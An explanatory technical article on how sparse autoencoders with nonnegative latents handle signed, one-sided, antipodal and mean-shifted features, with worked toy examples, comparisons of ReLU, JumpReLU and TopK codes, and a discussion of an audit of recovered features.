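# How nonnegative autoencoder latents represent features that can be positive or negative

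## What a sign means in an autoencoder's code

An autoencoder is a neural network made up of an encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers called a code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximation of the input. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train autoencoders on the internal states of other networks. They hope that each number in the code, called a latent, will match something a person can name, such as a topic, a language or a tone of voice. In most autoencoders used for this work, a latent can only be zero or positive. But some quantities a network might represent have two opposite ends, and a code without negative numbers has no obvious way to represent one of those ends.

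### Activations, directions and superposition

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). This list is called the activation, and it defines a point in a space with one dimension per entry. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes a feature as a direction in that space. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The best-known evidence for this picture comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

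A space of two dimensions has room for only two perpendicular directions. A network can still store more than two features in it, provided that the directions may overlap, and this is superposition. Take three features whose directions stand 120 degrees apart in a plane:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Multiplying the activation by a feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results gives a reading of that feature's strength. The reading for the first feature is 2, which is correct. The readings for the other two are both −1, although neither feature is present. Elhage and colleagues call such false readings interference, and a cut-off at zero removes the negative ones. The arrangement works well as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, so that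 few are present at once. In one of their experiments, a small network with two dimensions represented five features, each absent 90% of the time, by arranging them as the corners of a pentagon.

Now suppose the second and third features are both present with strength 1. The activation is (−1, 0), which equals −d₁. Allowing negative strengths therefore permits an explanation that is simpler than the true one but wrong, with only the first feature present at strength −1. Requiring nonnegative strengths and choosing the fewest features that reproduce the activation gives the right answer. But if the first feature had a genuine opposite, the simpler explanation could have been correct, and we can't tell which is correct from the activation alone.

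### What the encoder does with a negative number

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to get features back out of superposition. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, with z for the code, it consists of two equations:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation and x̂ its reconstruction. The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constant vectors b_enc and b_dec are what training adjusts. The code has far more entries than the activation: about 131,000 in the autoencoders that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B model, and 16 million in the largest that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained on GPT-4. Written out latent by latent, the second equation becomes

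x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where dᵢ, the i-th column of W_dec, is the decoder direction of latent i. Training pushes the squared distance between x and x̂ down while holding most of the latents at zero on any given input.

The numbers W_enc x + b_enc are the pre-activations, one for each latent, and the function σ determines which of them reach the decoder. Three choices of σ are common. ReLU replaces every negative pre-activation with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. JumpReLU instead zeroes every pre-activation below a positive threshold θ, which training sets separately for each latent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues motivate the threshold with a latent whose pre-activation is low, but not always negative, when its feature is absent. ReLU keeps the small positive values, so the latent is sometimes active without its feature. Lowering b_enc would prevent this, but would also make the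 latent's value too small when the feature is present. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input and sets the others to zero.

| Pre-activation | After ReLU | After JumpReLU, θ = 1 | After TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −5.0 has the largest magnitude in the first column, but all three rules set it to zero, which makes it indistinguishable from the −0.2 above it.

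TopK differs slightly because ranking numbers does not exclude negative ones. With k = 3, it would have kept −0.2. Gao and colleagues add a ReLU in their code to exclude negative values, and report that it makes no visible difference to training because the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive. Later designs include the ReLU from the start. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), on autoencoders for vision models, applies it before the top-k selection. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the same for language models, but selects from the pooled pre-activations of a whole batch of inputs.

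### Four things that can lie on one axis

Whether losing the −5.0 matters depends on what the number represented. It could have represented at least four things, and the same axis should be interpreted differently for each.

A signed feature has meaningful values on both sides of zero. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes an autoencoder with signed latents, gives male versus female and positive versus negative sentiment as examples. On a sentiment axis, a strongly negative value, which marks a hostile review, is as informative as a strongly positive value, which marks a glowing one.

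A one-sided feature is absent or present to some degree, and has no opposite. Elhage and colleagues give the example of tokens that refer to Martin Luther King. A text may or may not refer to him, but it can't refer to him by a negative amount. In their synthetic data, each feature is likewise either zero or between 0 and 1. Chris Olah describes this geometrically in a research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). As a feature grows in intensity, it traces out a ray that starts at zero and extends in only one direction.

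In antipodal superposition, a network stores two distinct features in opposite directions along one axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives references to Martin Luther King and clauses that describe music as examples of features. A network short of space might well store these two in opposite directions because they seldom occur together, even though they aren't opposites in meaning. If their strengths are x₁ and x₂, the network holds the single number x₁ − x₂. A positive value indicates the first feature and a negative value the second. If both are present at full strength, the number is zero, just as when both are absent, so the network can't distinguish the two cases.

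The last possibility is a quantity that looks signed only because its mean has been subtracted. For example, a token's position in a document is a count that goes up from the first token. Subtracting the average position gives every token in the first half a negative value, even though position has no opposite. The same happens to a one-sided feature. If it has strength 1 on a tenth of all inputs and is absent from the rest, its mean is 0.1, so subtracting the mean gives 0.9 where the feature is present and −0.1 where it is absent.

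This matters in practice because sparse autoencoders subtract a vector from each activation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, subtract b_dec before encoding and add it back after decoding, which amounts to shifting all the activations by a fixed vector. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, identify the same vector with a "centering term" in the decomposition. Zero in the code therefore does not correspond to zero in the activation. For a sparse feature, the pressure towards few active latents helps to put the zero in the right place, because in the example above a latent that is zero when its feature is absent is active on a tenth of the inputs, whereas one measured from the mean would be active on all of them. This pressure does not help with a quantity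 like position, which every token has.

| On the axis | Well above zero | At zero | Well below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed feature | One end, such as praise | Neutral, or the question does not arise | The other end, such as blame |
| One-sided feature | Present | Absent | Nothing of its own; perhaps interference |
| Two antipodal features | The first feature | Neither, or both equally | The second feature |
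| Mean-subtracted quantity | More than average | Average | Less than average, possibly none |

A histogram of values along the axis can't reliably distinguish a signed feature from an antipodal pair, because both can produce a peak at zero with a tail on either side. The only way to tell them apart is to look at which inputs fall in each tail and check whether the two groups are opposites in any sense other than pointing in opposite directions.

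### Orientation and contrast

"Sign" has two distinct senses here. It can refer to orientation (which end of an axis is labeled positive) or to contrast (whether the two ends oppose each other at all).

In a code that allows both signs, orientation is arbitrary. Each latent contributes zᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction, and

zᵢdᵢ = (−zᵢ)(−dᵢ)

so one may negate a latent and its decoder direction together without changing x̂. Nor does a sparsity penalty object, if it depends only on the size of zᵢ. This is sign-flip symmetry. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) counts the consequences for dictionary learning, the general problem of finding a set of directions from which sparse combinations rebuild the data: with p directions there are 2ᵖ equally good solutions that differ in nothing but signs, and more if one also reorders the directions. The ambiguity is an old acquaintance.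 According to *Dictionary Identification* (2009), it has been well known since the development of independent component analysis, an earlier method for unmixing signals, and the paper accordingly asks only when an algorithm can recover the true directions up to their order and sign.

Reversing the signs of a latent and its decoder direction together preserves the contrast between texts. Suppose one training run assigns 2 to glowing reviews and −2 to hostile ones, and a second run, with different random starting values, assigns −2 and 2. Both runs represent the same contrast, with the reviews four units apart on opposite sides of zero. A positive value therefore has no meaning until we know which way the latent's decoder direction points. The two kinds of review have opposite signs in either case, but this alone doesn't show that they are opposite in meaning. The latent may instead represent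 two unrelated features as an antipodal pair, pointing in opposite directions along the same line.

In a nonnegative code, the sign of zᵢ can be flipped only when zᵢ is zero, so a latent that is ever active has only one possible orientation. It either adds some amount of its decoder direction dᵢ or adds nothing. A positive value therefore always means more of dᵢ, which makes it easier to label thousands of latents. The constraint does not determine whether −dᵢ means anything. The opposite direction may have its own latent, be captured by a shifted zero point, or be missing from the code, and the values of latent i alone are not enough to tell which.

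### Signed and nonnegative codes before language models

Both conventions are much older than language models. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) represented patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of learned basis images, with most weights near zero. It tried three measures of sparseness, |x|, log(1 + x²) and −e^(−x²), each of which penalizes x and −x equally. The weights could be negative, and a negative weight turns a bright bar on a dark background into a dark bar on a bright one. Edges in photographs occur in both polarities, so it makes sense to use one basis image for both.

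One argument against negative weights is that they let features cancel. In *Non-negative sparse coding*, Hoyer observes that subtraction conflicts with the intuitive idea of building a whole from parts. Nonnegative matrix factorization, which doesn't allow subtraction, had found recognisable lips, noses and eyes in images of faces, while principal component analysis, whose weights can be positive or negative, found patterns that covered the whole face. Another argument was biological, since neurons cannot fire at a negative rate. But Hoyer also showed that nonnegativity was not always enough to recover the underlying features. He made 3 × 3 pixel images from ten features, six single bars and four double ones. Nonnegative matrix factorization with ten components failed to recover even all the single bars, but it found all ten features when he added a sparseness penalty.

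Requiring a code to be nonnegative changes the directions themselves as well as their coefficients. *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model* (2021) points out that the constraint acts during learning and forces the method to find basis functions that combine without inverting contrast, so the result differs from a signed code with the negative part cut off.

Work on word vectors used both kinds of code. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work and cites a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues applied a nonnegative sparse method to word vectors and raised precision on a test of human interpretability from 46% to 92%. The baseline, singular value decomposition, was neither nonnegative nor sparse, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from nonnegativity.

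Sparse autoencoders for language models adopted the nonnegative convention, apparently without much debate. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods of dictionary learning before settling on an autoencoder with a ReLU. They chose it because it scales to very large datasets and because its encoder is about as powerful as a layer of the network under study, which makes it less likely to recover features that the network itself could not use. Neither reason concerns sign. Nonnegative matrix factorization makes cancellation impossible by requiring the data, the basis and the weights all to be nonnegative. Sparse autoencoders apply this constraint only to the code. Their decoder directions can have negative entries, so two active latents with opposite decoder directions can cancel each other.

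*AbsTopK* argues that requiring latents to be nonnegative splits a two-ended concept into two latents or loses one end entirely, and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that using two latents for each such axis doubles the space it takes up in the dictionary. Both objections assume that these axes really are signed features, but the code's sign convention makes that hard to tell. A researcher using a nonnegative code may count two features where a signed code would show one, and may read a latent at zero as the absence of a concept when its opposite is fully present. With a signed code, or with a variational autoencoder, whose latents normally take either sign, the researcher may instead mistake concepts that merely share an axis for opposites.

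## One signed variable passed through a ReLU autoencoder

Suppose an activation varies along only one axis, so that x = a·d, where d is a unit vector and a is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. For example, a could be the sentiment of a review, from most hostile (−1) to most glowing (1). Since a has mean 0 and variance 1/3, an autoencoder that output zero for every input would have a mean squared error of 1/3, which is a baseline for the errors below.

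Two numbers besides the error describe a code: L0, the average number of nonzero latents per input, and the total activation, the sum of the latents' values averaged over inputs. The total activation is meaningful only if the decoder directions have a fixed length. Otherwise, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, scaling the encoder down and the decoder up can make the latents' values arbitrarily small without changing the reconstruction. All decoder directions in this example have length 1.

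### Three codes for the same variable

The first code rests on an identity:

a = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a)

If a is 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.7 − 0, and if a is −0.7, it is 0 − 0.7. An autoencoder can use this identity with two latents, z₁ = ReLU(a) and z₂ = ReLU(−a), whose decoder directions are d and −d:

x̂ = z₁d + z₂(−d) = a·d

This is a split pair, meaning two nonnegative latents that have opposite (in practice, nearly opposite) decoder directions and together cover one axis. The error is 0. Exactly one latent is active unless a is 0, so L0 is 1. The total activation averages 0.5, the mean of |a|.

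Networks trained with ReLU can learn such pairs without being designed to. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) compared each filter in the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, with the filter most nearly opposite to it. Many filters had an almost exact negative, though this was less common in deeper layers. Shang and colleagues then built such pairs into the network by replacing ReLU with a function that turns each number x into the pair ReLU(x), ReLU(−x). On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a network with this function and half the usual number of filters had an average error rate of 9.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original, which had twice as many parameters.

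The second code needs only one latent. The encoder bias adds 1 to a, so the latent is z = a + 1. This is never negative, and ReLU leaves it alone. A decoder bias of −d then undoes the shift:

x̂ = (a + 1)d − d = a·d

The error is again 0 and L0 is again 1, but the total activation is 1, twice that of the pair. The latent is now 1 for a neutral review and 0 only for the most hostile review.

The third code uses the single latent ReLU(a) with no bias. It reproduces positive values exactly and turns every negative value into 0. Half the inputs are negative, and the average of a² among them is 1/3, so the error is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, or half the variance. L0 is 0.5 and the total activation is 0.25.

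A decoder bias and a change of scale improve on this. Finding the best values for both is an ordinary linear regression of a on r = ReLU(a). The ingredients are

mean of r = 1/4

variance of r = 1/6 − 1/16 = 5/48

covariance of a and r = 1/6

The slope is the covariance divided by the variance of r, which is 1.6, and the intercept is −1.6 × 1/4 = −0.4. The remaining error is

1/3 − (1/6)² ÷ (5/48) = 1/15

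which is a fifth of the variance. Most of the improvement comes from a good guess. When the latent is 0, the reconstruction is −0.4·d, whether a was −0.1 or −1. The reconstruction is closer on average, but it still contains no information about how negative a was.

Raising the encoder bias recovers that information gradually. With a bias of 0.5, the latent is ReLU(a + 0.5), which is active on 75% of inputs, and the error after the best rescaling is 1/84, less than 4% of the variance. With a bias of 1, the latent is active on practically every input and the error is 0. This is the second code. A single nonnegative latent can therefore represent more of the negative values only by being active more often.

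### When the variable is usually zero

Features are usually sparse. Most texts are not reviews, for example, so suppose instead that a is exactly 0 on 90% of inputs and uniform between −1 and 1 on the other 10%. The variance of a then falls to 1/30.

The split pair is now active on a tenth of the inputs, so its L0 is 0.1. The shifted latent equals 1 whenever a is 0, so its L0 is still 1.

| Code | Uniform: variance lost | Uniform: L0 | Uniform: total activation | Mostly zero: variance lost | Mostly zero: L0 | Mostly zero: total activation |
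|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split pair | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Shifted latent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(a), no bias | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| ReLU(a), rescaled, with bias | 20% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 48% | 0.05 | 0.026 |

The last row changes the most. In the uniform case, an inactive latent was good evidence that a was negative, so a bias could supply a sensible guess. In the sparse case, the latent is inactive on 95% of inputs, and a is 0 on nearly all of them. The average of a over those inputs is only about −0.03, so the bias barely helps, and the autoencoder loses nearly half the variance whatever scale it uses.

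### What each kind of sparsity pressure favours

An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the latents' absolute values to the loss, where λ sets its strength. One might expect it to discourage the use of two latents for one axis. It doesn't, because

|a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a)

The right-hand side is the pair's contribution to the penalty, and the left-hand side is what a single signed latent with value a would contribute. They are equal on every input because L1 adds up the sizes of the values, regardless of how many dictionary entries they are split across. The shifted latent's total activation is twice the pair's in the uniform case and twenty times in the sparse one, so its penalty is larger.

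The L1 penalty discourages the two halves of a pair from being active together. If a is 0.7, the values (0.7, 0), (0.8, 0.1) and (1.7, 1) all give the same reconstruction, because the second latent cancels part of the first. Their sums are 0.7, 0.9 and 2.7. The first sum is the smallest possible, because reaching a point at distance 0.7 with directions of length 1 takes values that add up to at least 0.7.

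TopK doesn't penalize the size of the latents' values, so it allows many other exact codes. Take two latents whose directions lie 60 degrees to either side of d. Each has half its length along d, and their sideways parts are opposite. To reconstruct 0.5·d, both must have the value 0.5, for a total of 1, where a latent pointing along d would need only 0.5. TopK adds no penalty for the larger total, as long as both latents can be among the k active ones.

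Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found this in language models. In the middle layers of the models they studied, a single axis carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance, because a few entries of the activation are enormous on certain tokens. TopK autoencoders trained from different random starting points rebuilt that axis from different sets of 38 to 106 partly aligned latents. The opposed pairs that others have found in Gemma Scope, a published collection of autoencoders, also lie along this dominant axis. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another training run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the dominant axis changed by less than 1%. The calculation for a single axis predicts only part of this result. It implies that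 L1 should prefer latents that point straight along the axis, but the penalty didn't reduce the set of latents to one or two, and 73% of the top 50 were still only partly aligned with the axis.

An L0 penalty adds a fixed amount λ to the loss for every active latent. In the uniform case, both exact codes have an L0 of 1, so their penalties are equal. In the sparse case, the pair's penalty is one tenth of the other code's.

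A limited dictionary can rule out the pair by leaving only one latent for the axis. In the uniform case, the shifted latent is then the obvious choice, since it has no reconstruction error. In the sparse case, the shifted latent is still active on every input, so under an L0 penalty its average loss is λ. The rescaled ReLU(a) has an error of about 0.016 and a total loss of 0.016 + 0.05λ. Leaving the axis out of the code gives a loss of 0.033, the whole variance. The one-sided latent has the lowest loss of the three for any λ between about 0.017 and 0.35, so over a wide range of penalties the best single latent discards one end of the axis. If a second latent is available, the pair has a lower loss than the one-sided latent for nearly all of that range.

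*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* shows the same choice with many axes at once. The data had 512 dimensions and 128 signed axes, each present on 5% of inputs and positive 70% of the time when present. The experiment compared nonnegative autoencoders with 128 latents, one for each axis, and with 256. The score for each axis was the factor by which the autoencoder's estimates should be multiplied to best match the true values. It was calculated separately for positive and negative values, and a perfect autoencoder would score 1 on both. With 128 latents, a gated autoencoder, which computes whether a latent is active separately from how large its value is, scored 0.59 on positive values and −0.05 on negative ones. The score near zero means that the estimates for negative values are best ignored almost entirely. With 256 latents, the scores were 1.02 and 1.04.

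Shifted latents would have represented 128 axes with 128 latents without loss, but all 128 would have been active on every input. The gated autoencoder had about nine active at a time.

Having enough latents for pairs was necessary in this experiment but not sufficient. A plain ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty scored 0.89 and −2.09 even with 256 latents, and its reconstruction error was barely lower than with 128. Part of the problem is that L1 also distorts the values of the latents it leaves active, including those in a split pair.

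### A gap around zero

When a is positive, the L1 penalty shrinks one half of the pair. The loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at z = 0 if a − λ/2 is negative. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) calls this shrinkage and gives the example of λ = 1, where the autoencoder reconstructs a value of 1 as 1/2. The other half shrinks in the same way when a is negative, so both latents are inactive when a is between −λ/2 and λ/2.

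A threshold produces the gap without the shrinkage. If both latents of the pair have a JumpReLU threshold of 0.2, every input with a between −0.2 and 0.2 is encoded as zero. In the uniform case, this is 20% of inputs. Mildly favourable, neutral and mildly hostile reviews therefore get the same code.

The error barely registers this. It is the average of a² over the gap, counted over all inputs:

½ × (2 × 0.2³ / 3) ≈ 0.0027

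That is 0.8% of the variance. In general, a threshold t on both latents sets a fraction t of the inputs to zero but loses t³ of the variance, because the values it removes are the smallest. L0 falls from 1 to 0.8. An autoencoder can therefore score very well on reconstruction and sparsity while losing the sign of a fifth of its inputs.

An L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 would create a gap of the same width, but it would also reduce every surviving value by 0.2, raising the error from 0.8% to about 10% of the variance. Avoiding this shrinkage is much of the reason to use thresholds, for both signed and one-sided features.

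An L0 penalty produces a threshold by itself. Setting a value a to zero adds a² to the error and removes a penalty of λ, so it lowers the total loss whenever |a| is below the square root of λ. A threshold of 0.2 corresponds to a penalty of 0.04 per active latent. (*AbsTopK* derives the shifted ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK from such penalties in general, with nonnegativity as an added condition.) The two latents can have different thresholds, so the gap need not be symmetric. Thresholds of 0.1 on the positive latent and 0.3 on the negative one would also remove 20% of the inputs, but three quarters of the removed inputs would be negative.

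The same threshold affects the shifted latent differently. It sets a + 1 to zero when a + 1 is below 0.2, meaning a is below −0.8, which happens on 10% of inputs. The decoder then outputs −d, so it reconstructs all of these inputs as the most hostile review possible. The threshold doesn't change values near neutral.

### Moving the origin

Now suppose the variable a is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. A single latent ReLU(a) with no bias reproduces it exactly, with an L0 of 1 and a mean total activation of 1. A second latent pointing along −d would never be active, so a doesn't need to be split between two latents.

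But these are the same data as in the uniform case, shifted by one unit along the axis. The code is also the same shifted latent, which needed a decoder bias of −d only because the variable began at −1. Whether a variable has a negative side depends on the decoder bias, because the autoencoder represents the variable's values relative to that point.

The choice of zero can be made explicit. Put the decoder bias at b·d and let a pair of latents measure from there, with values ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). Every choice of b gives an exact reconstruction. The total activation is the average distance between a and b, and this is smallest when b is the median of a. For a variable from 0 to 2:

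| Decoder bias | Latent along d | Latent along −d | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Active on all inputs | Never active | 1 |
| 0.5·d | Active on 75% | Active on 25% | 0.625 |
| d | Active on 50% | Active on 50% | 0.5 |

L0 is 1 in every row. So if the bias is free to move, an L1 penalty still favours splitting the range in the middle between two latents, even though the variable has no negative values and one latent would be enough.

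The reconstruction error does not determine a latent's zero point. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows why theoretically for autoencoders with nonnegative codes. A free decoder bias absorbs any error in the mean, so the reconstruction term depends only on how the latents and activations deviate from their averages. Replacing a latent a with a + 1 leaves its deviations unchanged, so only the nonnegativity condition and the sparsity penalty distinguish the two.

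The starting value of the decoder bias can also matter. If a runs from 0 to 2 and the bias starts at zero, a latent whose encoder points along −d has the pre-activation −a, which is negative on almost every input. ReLU then outputs zero and passes no gradient back to the latent's weights, so the latent is dead from the start. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this in real autoencoders by starting the bias at the centre of the activations. Its default centre is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, which on a line is the ordinary median. In an autoencoder trained on the protein model ESM3, this change reduced the share of latents that were dead by the end of training from about 75% to almost none.

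In the one-variable example, centring sets the bias to d. The latent along −d then has pre-activation 1 − a, which is positive for half the inputs, so it can learn. Centring therefore keeps this latent from dying, but it also means that a split pair of latents represents a quantity that has no opposite.

A mostly absent feature is much less ambiguous, because the pressure towards few active latents holds zero at the value that most inputs share.

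### Rays and lines

One nonnegative latent covers a ray that starts at the decoder bias and points along d. Adding a second latent with the opposite direction extends this ray to a whole line.

The shifted latent needs no second ray because a has a smallest value, and its ray can start there. If a followed a normal distribution, which has no smallest value, some inputs would fall below the start of the ray for any finite shift. A larger shift would make these inputs rarer but would increase the total activation.

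With more latents, the rays combine. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the reconstructions of a nonnegative code as lying in a cone, the set of points reachable by adding nonnegative amounts of the active latents' directions. For instance, two directions at right angles give a quarter of a plane. Four latents in opposed pairs along both axes cover the whole plane, but so do three latents with directions 120 degrees apart. Two signed variables can therefore be represented with three nonnegative latents, though the code can be less sparse. To reach a point directly opposite one of the three directions, both of the other latents must be active, and their values add up to twice the point's distance from the origin. An opposed pair along that line would reach the point with one active latent and half the total activation.

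Representing a signed variable *a* with two nonnegative latents also lets a downstream model weight its positive and negative sides separately, so the model's response can change slope at zero. A classifier could treat hostile reviews as strong evidence and glowing ones as no evidence, which it could not do with a single weight on *a*. *Energy-Based Spherical Sparse Coding* (2017) splits signed codes for this reason before classifying images, noting that a dictionary element and its negative need not have opposite visual meanings. Splitting also preserves information that can be lost when signed codes are added. If one part of an image has the value 0.5 and another has −0.5, the signed values add up to 0, as they would if both parts were blank, while the split values add up to 0.5 on each side.

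## Two features stored in opposite directions of a toy network

Elhage and colleagues worked out antipodal superposition in a network small enough to solve by hand. Its input is a list x of feature strengths, its hidden layer has fewer units than there are features, and its task is to output the same list again:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The network stores feature i along the direction Wᵢ, a column of the matrix W, and reads it back out along the same direction. The features are one-sided, with strengths from 0 to 1. Training adjusts W and the bias b to bring x′ close to x.

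Suppose only feature i is present. The network's output for some other feature j is then

ReLU((Wⱼ · Wᵢ)xᵢ + bⱼ)

and the correct output is 0, so anything else is interference. Without the ReLU, an overlap of either sign would cause it, and Elhage and colleagues show that a linear network therefore never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU and a bias of zero, negative overlaps are free. Exactly opposite directions, Wⱼ = −Wᵢ, are the extreme case.

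### Two features in one hidden unit

With a single hidden unit, each feature's direction is a number. If W = [1, −1] and the bias is zero, the hidden unit's value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| x₁ | x₂ | h | Output for feature 1 | Output for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
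| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network reproduces the first three rows exactly. In the fourth, both features are present, and the network outputs the stronger one at reduced strength and zero for the other. In the last row, the features cancel completely, so no decoder could recover them from the hidden unit.

How much this failure matters depends on how often both features are present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the error for features that are either 0 or 1 and independently present with probability p. The antipodal scheme gets both features wrong when both are present, so its total squared error averages 2p². Storing one feature exactly and always outputting 0 for the other has an average error of p, which is larger whenever p is below 1/2. A fairer comparison is with a method that outputs the unstored feature's average instead of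 0. Its error is p(1 − p), so the antipodal scheme has lower error only when p is below 1/3. For features present on 5% of inputs, the antipodal scheme's error is 0.005 and the alternative's is 0.0475.

The network needs the nonlinearity to read the features as well as to store them. At p = 0.05, the ReLU outputs account for about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear estimate of x₁ from h accounts for exactly half at any p, because half of the variance in h comes from the other feature. Shi and colleagues conclude that a feature may still be present when a linear probe, a linear model trained to read a feature from activations, scores poorly.

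Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on the two-feature problem, varying how rare both features were and how heavily the loss weighted the second. Each trained network used its hidden unit to store only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp and matched those predicted by comparing the losses of the three solutions.

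### Pairs in larger networks

The same arrangement appears in networks with more dimensions. With five features in two dimensions, each absent 80% of the time, the network stored the four most important features as two antipodal pairs and dropped the fifth. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five as a pentagon. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed near one half over a wide range of sparsity, and the features had formed antipodal pairs.

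Any negative overlap between two features' directions causes no error when only one of the features is present, so the directions don't have to be exactly opposite. They end up that way partly because space is limited. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid every positive overlap, and reaching that limit takes m perpendicular axes with a feature at each end. In this arrangement, each feature interferes only with the one opposite it, so errors seldom add up when several features are present.

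Whether a network stores two features in opposite directions depends partly on whether they occur together. When Elhage and colleagues made certain features mutually exclusive, the networks stored them in opposite directions. Features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions where space allowed. This fits the table above, because its last two rows don't apply to features that never occur together.

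Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reports a related tendency in toy networks trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs. These networks dropped more features than ordinary ones, and the features they kept had a total overlap of about −1 with the others, which Elimadi interprets as antipodal storage. But the total alone doesn't distinguish antipodal storage from three directions 120 degrees apart, where each feature has two overlaps of −1/2.

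### An audit of recovered features

The problem from the previous section also arises for an autoencoder trained on the hidden activations of such a network, but here the experimenter knows what is on each side of zero. A July 2026 audit of sparse autoencoders used a toy network that had 32 features and 8 hidden dimensions and represented 22 of the features well. The audit compared two TopK autoencoders with 128 latents each, one keeping 4 latents active per input and the other 13.

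Each feature was first matched to the latent whose decoder direction had the largest absolute cosine with the feature's direction. A cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, so taking the absolute value counts opposite directions as a perfect match. A feature counted as recovered if the absolute cosine was at least 0.9. The autoencoder with 4 active latents recovered all 22 features in each of three training runs, while the one with 13 recovered 11% on average. The audit therefore calls the autoencoder with 13 active latents degraded, although its reconstruction error was about 34 times lower.

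Two interventions then tested whether each matched latent affected its feature's output as the latent's direction suggested. Ablation uses inputs that contain only the feature in question. It sets the matched latent to zero, decodes the latents, passes the result through the toy network's output layer and measures how far the feature's output falls. The ablation specificity is this drop divided by the average change in all the other outputs. Steering uses inputs without the feature, sets the latent to a fixed value and computes the same kind of ratio for the rise in the feature's output. The audit also recorded how often each latent was active when its feature was present.

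In the good autoencoder, most matches passed the ablation test easily. The median ablation specificity was 168.8, so removing a latent typically changed its own feature's output far more than other features' outputs. But for 2 of the 22 features, the matched latent never activated when the feature was present, so ablating it changed nothing.

The degraded autoencoder did much worse. Its median specificity was zero because the matched latents of 17 of the 22 features never activated. Those 17 are 77% of all matched features, most of which had already failed the cosine test. The audit's summary wrongly describes them as 77% of the features that passed the recovery threshold. At a recovery rate of 11%, only two or three of the 22 passed, and the audit identifies only one inactive latent with a match above the threshold, at a cosine of 0.92.

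A second run of the whole experiment, with training made fully deterministic, changed these counts considerably:

| | 4 active latents, original run | 4 active latents, rerun | 13 active latents, original run | 13 active latents, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features recovered, of 22 | 22 | 22 | 11% on average over three runs | 18 |
| Inert matches | 2 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 3 of the 18 recovered |
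| Median ablation specificity | 168.8 | 133.8 | 0 | 68.3 |

On a different build of the same software, the last column had 19 recovered features and 4 inert ones. The good autoencoder's result is therefore fairly stable across these two runs, while the degraded one's depends heavily on the details of training. With 18 of 22 features recovered, the degraded autoencoder is no longer clearly degraded.

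The audit attributes most of the original 17 failures to competition, meaning that other latents repeatedly displaced the matched latent from the top 13. Sign may also explain some of the failures. If no latent lies close to a feature, the latent with the largest absolute cosine may well point away from it, and a ReLU would then keep that latent at zero.

### A latent that cannot read a feature but can steer it

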